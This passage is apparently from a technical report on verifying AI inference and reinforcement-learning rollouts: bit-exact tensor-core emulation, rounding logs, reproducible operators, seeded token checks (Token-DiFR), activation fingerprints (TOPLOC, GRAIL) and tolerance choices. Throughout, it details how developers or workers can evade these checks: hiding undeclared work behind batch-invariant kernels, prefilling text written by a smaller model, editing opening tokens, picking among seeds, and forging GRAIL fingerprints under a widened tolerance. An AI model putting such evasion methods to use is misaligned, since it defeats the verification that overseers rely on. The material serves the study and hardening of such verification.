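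A simulator built on these rules matched real chips bit for bit on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. The tests covered three chip generations and the formats FP16, BF16 and FP8. The simulator also exactly reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

Tests on random numbers can miss rare cases, however. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that an earlier model of the V100 gave different results from the real chip for certain inputs. A similar error in a verifier's simulator could make an honest developer fail verification, so the simulator is worth testing on numbers that occur inside language models.

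### Emulating a transformer

Badash and colleagues leave attention and complete models to future work. Cankaya's emulator covers both for one dense model, Qwen3-4B. It starts from published descriptions of the tensor cores, including the one in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, and adds the software that runs on the cores.

A large matrix multiplication consists of many small tensor-core operations, and the kernel determines their order. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which is closed-source. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in how cuBLAS chooses kernels, but the library can report which kernel it would use for matrices of a given shape. Cankaya cataloged these choices for each chip and matched each kernel to one of four patterns of addition.

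The chip's approximations for exponentials and square roots can differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last place. Cankaya ran the chip's exponential instruction on every possible 32-bit input and saved the results in a 4 GB table, so the emulator can look them up without a GPU. The compiler also affects rounding, because it sometimes merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. The emulator has to merge the same operations.

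Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. The emulator reproduced the feed-forward block exactly on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. For the attention block, Cankaya compared 71 million intermediate values at a length of 4,000 tokens on an A100 and found no differences. The emulator also reproduced the complete 36-layer model on an A100, but Cankaya checked this only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

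These results depend on the emulator matching the right library. Cankaya first built it to match CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library, which often rounds differently from cuBLAS on short texts. On an L40 with 256 tokens, the two libraries disagreed on 71% of the values in one multiplication, usually by one or two units in the last place. With the catalog, the emulator also matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at every length tested, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100 at 100 tokens, it got 37.9% of the values in one multiplication wrong because cuBLAS used a kernel from a proprietary family called nvjet, which Cankaya had not yet modelled.

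Cankaya calls this an edge case that disappears with longer texts, but it may be much more common for rollouts. The tests processed each text all at once, as in prefill, so a 100-token text gave the multiplication 100 rows. A decode step with 100 active rollouts also gives it 100 rows, however long the rollouts are. The tests also did not cover the attention kernels that decode uses, which split the context. Checking rollouts exactly would require extending the emulator to cover decode steps.

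### How many processors this would take

Cankaya estimates the cost for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Each parameter takes about two arithmetic operations per token. Repeating 50 batches of 64 sequences, each 6,000 tokens long, therefore takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 × 64 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Three large server processors could do this in a day at 60% of their peak speed. For 500 batches with sequences of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya's figure is 275. Imitating the chip's order of addition probably multiplies both numbers by at least ten, to 30 and 2,750 or more. The sample doesn't have to grow with the size of the run, because the chance of catching false records depends on how many records the verifier checks.

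The upper figure is too low even on its own assumptions. It corresponds to processors running at peak speed, and at 60% of that speed it would be about 460 before the factor of ten. The formula also leaves out the part of attention that grows with context length, which would probably exceed everything else at 100,000 tokens.

The timings from Badash and colleagues suggest an overhead much larger than a factor of ten. Their simulator took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop processor, or roughly 3 billion operations per second. At that rate, a single 6,000-token sequence from Cankaya's example would take about five days, and the smaller of the two workloads would need some 16,000 such processors for a day. Badash and colleagues describe their code as a baseline and suggest a faster version that would run on GPUs using integer arithmetic. A server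 processor would also be faster than a laptop's. But until someone measures an optimized emulator on a large model, the figure of 30 processors is an optimistic guess.

### Logging rounding decisions

An older method, published by Srivastava and colleagues in 2024, requires no knowledge of the chip's arithmetic. The developer trains in a 64-bit format and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. The 64-bit results from different chips differ only in their last digits, so they nearly always round to the same 32-bit number.

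The exceptions occur near the midpoint between two neighbouring numbers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the developer rounds to whole numbers. If its chip computes 2.5001 and the verifier's computes 2.4999, the developer rounds to 3, but the verifier on its own would round to 2. The developer therefore logs "up", and the verifier follows the log and also rounds to 3.

Copying every rounding direction would cause new errors. If the developer's chip computes 3.0001, the value rounds down to 3. A verifier whose chip computes 2.9999 would also get 3 by ordinary rounding, but would get 2 by copying "down". The developer therefore logs a direction only when a value is near the midpoint between two rounded values, and otherwise logs "ignore".

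With this log, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from complete training runs on three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. After compression, the log for one training step was 18 to 20 MB for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, and 91 to 96 MB for ResNet-50, an image classifier. The verifier used only about 20 to 25 of the millions of entries in each step, but nobody could predict which ones it would need.

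The log would be far too large for current reinforcement learning. Each GPT-2 step covered only 512 tokens, so the log took about 40 KB per token. At that rate, the log for a step with 1,024 rollouts of 10,000 tokens would take about 400 GB, and a larger model would need more.

The log also gives a dishonest developer some freedom. If the developer knows which chip the verifier uses, it can find the values where the verifier will follow the log and choose which way each one is rounded. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that n such values allow 2ⁿ different models, or about a million for 20 values. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, so the developer could not use this freedom to insert a backdoor of its choice. A developer that records its own batch sizes might have a similar freedom, since it could pick a batch size that changes which of two nearly tied tokens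 is selected.

### One order of operations on all hardware

The company Gensyn makes the developer's and the verifier's hardware do arithmetic in the same order from the start. Its library of reproducible operators, RepOps, computes the outputs of a matrix multiplication in parallel but adds the products within each output in a fixed order. In the first version, which Arun and colleagues described in 2025, inference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 took 58% longer than with PyTorch, and training took 67% longer. That version ran on a single GPU and supported only FP32.

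When training runs can be reproduced exactly, a client can settle disputes about their results with little computation. If two companies report different results for the same run, they exchange hashes of their saved weights to find the first step where the hashes differ. They then compare hashes for each operation in that step to find the first mismatch. The client repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

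*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) extended RepOps to a complete pretraining run on 48 H100s. Anyone can repeat a step of this run on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple chip or CPU and get the same bits. The device computes each of the 48 GPUs' shares in turn and adds the results in the same order as the cluster did.

To make such different machines agree, RepOps had to fix more than the order of addition. It never merges a multiplication with an addition, and it replaces subnormal numbers with zero on every machine because Apple's GPUs do so. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position, much like the newer samplers in SGLang and vLLM.

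On one machine with eight GPUs, this training ran 6.8 times slower than an optimized PyTorch version in BF16. On six machines, where communication slowed both versions, it ran 5.2 times slower. These figures are much worse than the 67% from 2025, partly because the earlier comparison used PyTorch in FP32, which is far slower than BF16 on these chips. Donaghy and colleagues trained with 8-bit integers because reproducible BF16 was even slower, at 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. After 400 billion tokens, their model's training loss had drifted about 0.2 nats from the BF16 version's. Hashing the complete training state added another 6 seconds to a step of about 22 seconds.

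For inference, Gensyn's *Introducing REE* presents a package that runs more than 40 open models with RepOps. The package issues a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings. Another party can verify the receipt by running the same job on different hardware. A reinforcement-learning step would need both this package and the training version.

Cooper and colleagues built a narrower alternative. Its linear layers produced bitwise identical results on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs for every shape they tested.

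With RepOps, the verifier doesn't need to understand the developer's chips, but the developer's entire run is slower. Emulation adds work only for the verifier, and only for the samples it checks. A leading developer would hardly accept a fivefold slowdown, so RepOps seems better suited to small models, or to companies that sell computing to customers who don't trust them.

### What the emulators do not cover

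Cankaya's emulator handles only dense models, while most leading models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya read the code of Qwen3's expert layers and found no operation that the emulator lacks. The router, for example, multiplies matrices, converts the scores to probabilities and sorts them. Extending the emulator to mixtures of experts will probably work, but it will have to be more accurate, because routers amplify small errors.

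The emulator also covers only inference. In the backward pass, the developer would have to use deterministic kernels, because the recorded conditions do not fix the order of atomic additions. *ReplayAudit* (2026) takes this approach to fine-tuning, switching on deterministic settings and saving the state of the random-number generator, the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule along with the weights. Repeated steps then matched bit for bit, but only on matching hardware and software. Integer arithmetic would have made the same bits easier to reproduce on different hardware, but in tests some numbers were too large for the format.

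Chips from other manufacturers need their own emulators. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) provides models of AMD's equivalent of tensor cores and finds that these units compute sums of products quite differently from NVIDIA's. An emulator for a whole language model would also have to reproduce the behavior of AMD's kernels, compilers and special functions.

### Batch size as evidence

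Suppose a developer declares a batch of 32 rollouts but runs 40, and uses the other eight for work it wants to hide. With ordinary kernels, the extra rollouts will usually change the rounding in the declared ones. A verifier who repeats the batch with 32 rollouts will then get different bits and know that something is wrong.

With batch-invariant kernels, the replay matches whether the original batch held 32 requests or 40. The developer no longer has to record the batch size, but the verifier can no longer check it from the outputs. Fixed batch shapes, such as CoRun's, cause the same problem. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape so that a request's logits are identical whatever runs beside it. A developer could therefore fill the spare slots with undeclared work without changing any bit of the declared outputs.

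Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on the property the verifier wants to check. For batch size, this rule would conflict with the developer's interest in stable training, because the engine and the trainer need batch-invariant kernels to produce bitwise identical results. Some hidden work could also go undetected, because different batch sizes sometimes give the same bits, and a developer could choose an amount of hidden work that leaves the bits unchanged.

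The check also fails if the verifier uses a different chip without emulating the original. Cankaya replayed outputs from an A100 on an H100 and compared the effect of a wrong setting with the normal difference between the two chips. With the wrong attention implementation, the total difference was 10.5 times the normal one in prefill and 5 times in decode. With the wrong batch size, it was 1.08 times in prefill and 1.03 times in decode, which is too small a change to detect.

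## Checks that accept small differences

A verifier who cannot reproduce the developer's arithmetic bit for bit can still re-score a rollout and accept differences small enough to come from rounding. The verifier always feeds the model the recorded tokens, so a few mismatches do not invalidate the other comparisons, and a 10,000-token rollout gives 10,000 largely separate comparisons.

Rounding errors carry over from one position to the next through the stored keys and values, but they grow slowly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's internal values during generation and re-scoring for 2,000 prompts, and found that the differences increased only moderately with position.

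Re-scoring is also faster than generation, because in prefill a chip reads the model's weights from memory once for many tokens instead of once for each new token. *DiFR* reports three to five times the throughput. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that their checks run up to 100 times faster than generation. These figures probably measure different things, because a busy engine uses each reading of the weights for many requests, which raises its total throughput but does not shorten the wait for a single response. Xia, Tong and colleagues (2025) report that verification in their protocol, VeriLLM, takes about 1% of the resources that inference does.

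The drawback, as Cankaya points out, is that an approximate match leaves a dishonest developer some freedom that exact recomputation would remove.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, makes use of the sampling seed. The verifier re-scores the text to get the logits, generates the noise from the seed, and computes each token's Gumbel-max score z, which is its logit plus the temperature times its noise. Let t* be the recorded token and t̂ the token with the highest score on the verifier's machine. The gap between them is

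δ = z(t̂) − z(t*),

and the token's Token-DiFR score is min(δ, Δ), where Δ is a fixed cap.

δ is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token, and small if rounding changed a close choice. For example, scores of 2.32 and 2.31 give a δ of 0.01. A token from another model, or one sampled with different noise, may score 3 or 4 below the verifier's choice. If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removes the recorded token, δ is infinite. This occasionally happens to honestly generated tokens, and the cap keeps them from dominating the average.

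A single token is rarely conclusive, so the verifier averages the scores over a batch and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, it generates text with the declared settings on trusted hardware and re-scores that text to see how large the averages get. To accept several kinds of hardware, it can pool runs from all of them. The verifier also uses the scores from these runs to choose the cap. A cap at the 99.9th percentile worked well for detecting compressed weights, and a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

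The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 chat prompts at a temperature of 1, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The honest runs used either vLLM on one or four H200 or A100 GPUs, or Hugging Face Transformers on one H200. Each of the other runs changed one setting. The verifier always used vLLM on a single H200. The table shows the share of recorded tokens that matched the verifier's choice.

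| Run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Honest, one A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

*DiFR* reports over 98% agreement for honest runs, which holds for the two dense models but not for every honest run of the mixture-of-experts model. Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is so likely that almost any sampling noise selects it. Evidence about the seed therefore comes from the minority of positions where more than one token is reasonably likely.

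The table also shows the cause of the method's main failure. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a run at the wrong temperature on an H200 agrees with the verifier more often than an honest run on an A100. If the verifier accepts both kinds of chip, it can't distinguish the wrong temperature from benign noise.

The next table shows how well the averages separate honest from dishonest batches for this model when the honest runs come from vLLM on both kinds of chip. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a random dishonest batch scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The table uses a stricter version that considers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

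| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The method detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens by the ordinary measure, but needs up to 1,000 by the stricter one. For the two dense models, pooling the hardware made almost no difference, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change. A few thousand tokens were also enough to detect every change for Qwen3-30B-A3B, including a wrong temperature, when the verifier used the same chip, number of chips and engine as the provider.

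A reinforcement-learning rollout can run to 10,000 tokens, so one rollout may contain enough evidence, while a verifier of short chat replies has to combine evidence from many replies. However, the experiments stopped at 512 tokens, and benign noise is somewhat larger later in a text.

How quickly the method detects a wrong seed matters most for rollouts. If a rule fixes the seeds beforehand, about 100 tokens are enough to detect a response that the developer picked from extra attempts with other seeds.

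*DiFR* left the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of the pool. The average gap in these runs was 0.06 among tokens that passed the verifier's filters, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights. Nobody had cheated in these runs, but a threshold loose enough to accept them would also accept much of what the verifier is meant to catch.

Averaging can also hide rare faults. In another test, the sampler chose 1% of tokens at random from the two most likely candidates instead of following the model's probabilities. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not separate this fault from pooled honest noise. When the verifier kept only the largest gaps, by setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging, batches of 10,000 tokens gave perfect separation. Once the verifier has the logits, the per-token scores take no extra compute, so it can calculate several kinds of average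 from them.

Engines that use inverse-transform sampling need a different score. There, the recorded token t owns the segment from C(t−1) to C(t), and the seed gives a number u. The verifier allows for rounding by treating u as slightly blurred, with a standard deviation σ, and computes

ln [ Φ((C(t) − u)/σ) − Φ((C(t−1) − u)/σ) ],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is near zero if u lies well inside the segment, and strongly negative if it lies far outside. For speculative decoding, *DiFR* proposes that the engine also record whether it accepted each token from the draft model, replaced it, or added it as an extra, but does not test this.

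### Cross-entropy

If the verifier doesn't know the seed, it can still measure how likely the recorded text is. The cross-entropy of a recorded token t* is −ln p(t*), where p(t*) is the probability the verifier's model assigns to it. A token with a probability of 90% scores 0.11, and one with 1% scores 4.6. The verifier again averages over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

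Cross-entropy needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, such as compressed weights, but it was better at detecting a higher temperature, which Token-DiFR missed. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which raised the average cross-entropy for Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.27 to 0.29. The honest runs all averaged 0.27, regardless of hardware.

A dishonest provider can easily defeat the cross-entropy check, however. Compressing Qwen3-8B to 4 bits raises the average cross-entropy from 0.38 to 0.40, because the original model assigns slightly lower probabilities to the compressed model's tokens. If the provider also lowers the temperature to 0.89, the compressed model picks likely tokens more often and the average falls to 0.37. In tests of this trick on Llama 3.1 8B, cross-entropy detectors fell to near chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. Changing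 the temperature doesn't help the provider against Token-DiFR, because it creates new mismatches with the seeded draws.

Cross-entropy also depends on the text. A list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, so its cross-entropy is lower even if the model sampled both correctly. The average cross-entropy also changes as reinforcement learning updates the model. In trial runs for INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saw the model's entropy fall at first and then rise after about 150 steps, so a threshold set at the start of a run might not suit a later step. A verifier can reduce the problem by computing the entropy of its own probabilities at each position, which is the average cross-entropy that honest sampling would give there.

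At temperature 0 the seed doesn't matter, and cross-entropy and Token-DiFR behave much alike. *DiFR* used both to audit five companies that were selling access to Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's output was close to the uncompressed model's and SiliconFlow's was close to an 8-bit version's, consistent with what each company advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A high score shows that the output doesn't match the verifier's specification, but not why.

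### Fingerprints of internal values

Two models can produce the same token from quite different internal values, so a record of the tokens shows little about the computation behind them. The developer can therefore also save a fingerprint of those values during generation, and the verifier can compare it with a fingerprint it computes itself. Small changes in the values must cause only small changes in the fingerprint, so an exact hash would not work.

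TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, uses the last hidden state, which the model converts into logits. It keeps only the values of largest magnitude because these are the least sensitive to rounding. A small value is often the result of large positive and negative terms cancelling, so a tiny error in those terms can change it greatly. For the 2,048th token of responses from Llama 3.1 8B, the floating-point exponent matched between generation and re-scoring for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

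For every 32 new tokens, TOPLOC records 128 of these values. Storing each with its position would take six bytes, four of them for the position. TOPLOC avoids storing the positions by finding a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. For example, if there were only two points, a value of 10 at position 3 and a value of 12 at position 7, the polynomial could be 9x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. At position 3, 9 × 3 = 27 leaves 10, and at position 7, 9 × 7 = 63 leaves 12. A polynomial through 128 points has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With two more bytes for a number that maps the positions into the right range, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token. The full hidden states would take 8,192 bytes per token.

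The verifier re-scores the text, finds its own 128 largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. At positions the developer also recorded, the polynomial returns the developer's value; elsewhere it returns a meaningless number, which usually counts as a mismatch. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents agree, the mantissa differences have a mean above 10 units or a median above 8.

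TOPLOC classified every test case correctly, and these limits left a clear margin. Across different chips, numbers of chips and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 exponent mismatches, an average mantissa difference of at most 6.3 and a median difference of at most 4. Using a different model gave at least 125 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt gave at least 67, even when it was just a short instruction to praise tacos.

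Subtler changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues report only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and they expect to tell the two apart reliably only if the chip and attention kernel match. They also say that slight weight updates are difficult to detect.

Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, compresses the whole hidden state instead of picking out its largest values. The developer and the verifier use a shared seed to generate a random matrix P with k rows, where k might be 8, and D columns, where D is the size of the hidden state. The rows are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. The developer multiplies its hidden state a by P and saves the k resulting numbers. The verifier does the same with its own hidden state â, and measures the distance

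d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖.

A random projection shrinks all distances by roughly the same factor, so d is approximately proportional to the distance between the full hidden states. Every hidden-state value contributes to d, even when both sides would have picked the same token, so the method needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, four tokens were enough to separate 4-bit weights perfectly under the 1% limit. Separating an 8-bit key-value cache took about 16 tokens, compared with up to 10,000 for Token-DiFR.

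*DiFR* also measured how many bytes per token each kind of fingerprint needs to detect an 8-bit key-value cache with an AUC of 0.999. For Llama 3.1 8B on matching chips, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes and TOPLOC needed 0.63. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they needed 0.28 and 0.56 bytes when both sides used an H200, but 7.25 and 32 when the provider used an A100. The hardware difference made the fingerprints 26 to 57 times as large, a much bigger effect than the choice of method. Even at 32 bytes per token, the fingerprints for a 10,000-token rollout take up only 320 kilobytes.

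*Training Witnesses* (2026) applies similar projections to training updates. The projection matrix discards most directions, so a change that lies entirely in those directions does not affect the result. The verifier therefore also checks randomly chosen weights directly, and a false value must pass both tests to go undetected. The security proof addresses this weakness, but it assumes exact arithmetic and does not cover rounding.

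### Text that the model did not write

A more basic problem with internal fingerprints is that a match shows only that someone ran the text through the declared model, not that the model chose the words. A developer could have a small model or a person write a response, then run the finished text through the declared model in a single prefill pass and save the fingerprints from that pass. The verifier would do the same and get matching fingerprints.

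Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or a wrong temperature. Its AUC under the 1% limit stayed at about 0.51 however many tokens the batch contained. Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in TOPLOC.

The gap matters less to someone buying access to a model, because the provider still has to run the large model and saves only part of the cost. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where the text is the training data and the verifier wants to know where it came from. Token-DiFR closes most of the gap, because text from another source would have to match the seeded draws at almost every position to pass. The two methods complement each other because fingerprints detect small changes to the computation, while seeds tie the text to the sampler.

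### Rollouts from untrusted workers

Developers have already used such checks in live reinforcement learning, though for a different purpose. In May 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with rollouts that volunteers generated on their own GPUs. The company ran the trainer and the verifier itself and did not trust the volunteers, who might cut corners to collect rewards. Each step needed 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts.

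Jaghouar and colleagues describe a system in which each worker attached TOPLOC fingerprints to its rollouts, which slowed it by about 1%. Separate machines re-scored a random sample and usually finished within a minute, while the first rollouts of a step took about ten minutes to arrive. If a rollout file failed the check, the system penalized the worker and removed it from the pool.

Because TOPLOC does not check the sampling, the team added tests of the tokens. One test checks the probabilities that the large model gives to the recorded tokens. These normally cluster near 1, but if a small model writes the text and the large model only processes it, a second cluster appears near 0. To catch workers who stop early to save computation, another test required each rollout to reach the maximum length or finish with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This rule also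 rejects some correctly generated rollouts, since a model that gives the end marker a probability of 0.05 should stop there one time in twenty.

The system also stopped workers from choosing easy problems by selecting their prompts with a seed, which it computed from the worker's address, the training step and the number of files the worker had already submitted. But the seed did not fix the random draws used to generate responses, so a worker could have generated several responses to a prompt and submitted the one it preferred. The workers also ran the tests that scored the model's programs, and the listed check on rewards only required them to lie within set bounds.

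A month later, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a second version of TOPLOC that addresses sampling. It uses reproducible Gumbel noise, so verifiers can estimate the original draws in parallel from the finished text. Token-DiFR uses the same idea. The announcement gives no detection rates. The new version also handles models too large for one volunteer's machine, which are split among workers who each run a few layers and pass the result on. If the final output passes, the verifier accepts the whole group's work. Otherwise, it replays the stages in order and penalizes the first worker whose fingerprint does not match.

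### GRAIL

GRAIL (Guaranteed Rollout Authenticity via Inference Ledger) is a similar network in which anyone can earn rewards by generating rollouts. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes the network's first version, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Workers generate rollouts in windows of about six minutes, and validators check a sample of them in the next window. The validators also recompute the rewards. The randomness comes from drand, a public source of random numbers, according to the README from the project's GitHub account, one-covenant.

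GRAIL's fingerprint takes four bytes per token. In the first version, a worker took the 32 largest values of the hidden state and replaced each with a whole number bᵢ between −15 and 15, on a logarithmic scale that absorbs small rounding errors. It then computed

s = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + … + r₃₂b₃₂,

where the coefficients rᵢ are random whole numbers between −127 and 127. The validator computed s again at 16 positions and accepted a difference of up to 50, or somewhat more late in a text. Templar Research calculated that s has 121,921 possible values, of which a tolerance of 100 would accept 201. A guess would then succeed 0.16% of the time at one position, and practically never at all 16.

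These limits proved too tight for mixed hardware. The code change described in erfanMhi's *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap* (2026) raised the base tolerance, which was 30 by then, to 6,000. A tolerance of 30 left almost no room for rounding, because if a single value moves to the neighbouring whole number, s changes by that value's coefficient, which is larger than 30 about three-quarters of the time.

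The change also reduced the number of values from 32 to 16 and sorted them by their position in the hidden state instead of their size. When values were sorted by size, a rounding difference could swap two nearly equal values and pair each with the other's coefficient. Sorting by position prevents this. But rounding can still push one value out of the top 16 and bring in another, which shifts all the values between them to new coefficients. This may be why the tolerance had to rise so far. The developers set the tolerance by comparing results from three types of GPU and six models at a total of 545 million positions. The largest difference between honest results left a margin of 27%.

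According to the code change, the chance of forging the fingerprint at 32 positions is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. That figure fits a calculation that treats s as equally likely to take any of about two billion values. If the whole numbers and coefficients still have the ranges that Templar Research described, s now lies between −30,480 and 30,480, and a tolerance of 6,000 covers a fifth of that range. Because s is a sum of random positive and negative terms, its values also cluster around zero. A worker who always sent 0 would then pass at more than 80% of positions, and at all 32 with a probability between 0.2% and 25%, depending on how large the values are. On these assumptions, widening the tolerance to accept different GPUs removed most of the fingerprint's protection against forgery.

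GRAIL's other checks were developed in response to attacks on the live network in which the fingerprints still matched. Some workers generated text with a smaller model and used the right one only for the prefill pass. Others changed the first few tokens of a response to insert a shortcut or the answer itself. The model being trained then learned that it no longer had to reason, and its responses became much shorter.

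The validators now also check the probability that the correct model assigns to each recorded token. Templar Research found that the 10th percentile of these probabilities was the most reliable statistic it tried, sometimes with the median as a second test. If a smaller model wrote the text, more of the tokens have low probabilities and the 10th percentile falls. The validators compute it once for the whole response and once for the beginning, where workers hide their edits. Honest rollouts sometimes fail this test, so a worker is penalized only if many of its rollouts fail in the same window. A failed fingerprint, by contrast, leads to an immediate ban of about two hours.

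Some of the false alarms occurred because the validators computed probabilities without the temperature and repetition penalty that the workers used, which made some honestly sampled tokens look impossible. erfanMhi added both settings to the validators' calculation but left out the top-k and top-p filters, because rounding differences between prefill and decode too often change which tokens the filters remove.

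A separate check compares the log-probabilities that the worker reports with the validator's own. For each of 32 positions, the validator computes

exp(|difference in log-probability|) − 1,

and the rollout passes if the median is at most 0.10, which corresponds to a 10% difference in probability. In 430,650 honest trials on three types of GPU, with different batch sizes and attention kernels, no median exceeded 0.066. If the trials are typical of real use, the false alarm rate is probably below one in 100,000. But a median ignores large differences at up to 15 of the 32 positions, so this check would not notice a few altered tokens. A worker who runs finished text through the right model can also report the right log-probabilities for it.

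GRAIL's worker software computes its evidence this way. Four GPUs generate text with SGLang, and another four run the finished text through a separate copy of the model to produce the fingerprints and log-probabilities. A worker who took the text from elsewhere would run the same second stage as an honest one. Without a check against seeded draws, only the statistics of the token probabilities can distinguish the two.

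A verifier also has to know which training step's weights generated a rollout. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of a model's BF16 weights stay the same from one step to the next, because most updates are too small to change the rounded value. Changes in the other 1% will alter the hidden states slightly, but perhaps less than switching from one GPU to another does. A tolerance wide enough for mixed hardware may therefore accept a rollout generated with the previous step's weights as if it came from the current ones.

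## How wide a tolerance a verifier can accept

After replaying a rollout, a verifier must decide whether to accept it. The strictest rule requires the numbers to match bit for bit, and a looser one requires only the tokens to match. A still looser rule allows tokens to differ where the top candidates were almost tied. The loosest rule accepts any batch of rollouts whose average difference over thousands of tokens stays below a threshold.

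Under any of the four rules, a verifier needs the weights, the prompts, the recorded tokens, the seeds and the sampling settings to check the sampling as well as the model.

| Rule | What else the developer must supply | Honest rollouts that fail | Deviations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | A hash of internal values and a full record of the chip, software, division of work and batch sizes | Those with a mistake in the record, atomic additions or a kernel the verifier can't reproduce | Changes that leave every bit the same, such as undeclared requests next to batch-invariant kernels |
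| Identical tokens | The same record, or an engine that guarantees repeatable tokens | Almost all long ones, if the verifier's arithmetic differs | Changes to the computation too small to alter a token |
| Differences only at near ties | Nothing | Those with even one large difference | Any choice between nearly tied tokens |
| Statistical threshold | Nothing, or fingerprints for a more sensitive check | A share that the verifier chooses, often 1% | Deviations that add up to no more than benign noise |

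### Identical tokens and near ties

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often ordinary batching changes a token. They ran each request in a batch and again with batch-invariant kernels, always picking the most probable token, and recorded where the two outputs first differed. Across five models and three problem sets, the token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of positions where all earlier tokens matched. About 5% of 1,000-token responses would be unchanged at the lower rate, and about two in a million at the higher rate. A verifier can therefore require identical tokens only if it reproduces the original arithmetic or the engine makes the tokens repeatable, as LLM-42 from Gond and colleagues does.

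*MarginGate* runs LLM-42's check only where the top two logits are close. Its results also show how a near-tie rule would treat honest rollouts. With Llama 3.1 8B, 4.1% of positions had a gap below 0.5, and correcting the changed tokens at those positions made 97.5% of responses match the reference. To make every response match, Chu and colleagues had to raise the gap limit from 0.5 to 4. The higher limit covered 18.6% of positions, and at a gap of 4 the top token is 55 times as likely as the runner-up.

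The share of positions within the limit that worked for every response ranged from 4.9% for a small Llama model to 49.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Only a few limits were tried for each model, so somewhat smaller ones might have been enough. But the DeepSeek model needed a limit of 16, a logit gap at which the top token is almost nine million times as likely as the next. In about 10% of the cases where its token changed between runs, the other run's token was not among the top 50. The largest difference measured in any of this model's leading logits was 3.9, which could close a gap of at most 7.8. Either much larger differences occasionally occur, or something besides ordinary rounding changed those tokens.

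With seeded sampling, two tokens nearly tie when their Gumbel-max scores are almost equal. *DiFR* reports the distribution of the score gap between the verifier's choice and the recorded token, excluding tokens that the verifier's filters removed. In honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, checked on an H200, one token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.0 and one in 10,000 had a gap above 6.5. To accept most honest 10,000-token rollouts from A100s, the verifier would need a limit above 6.5. But 99.9% of the tokens sampled with the wrong seed had gaps below 6.7, so almost all of them would pass too.

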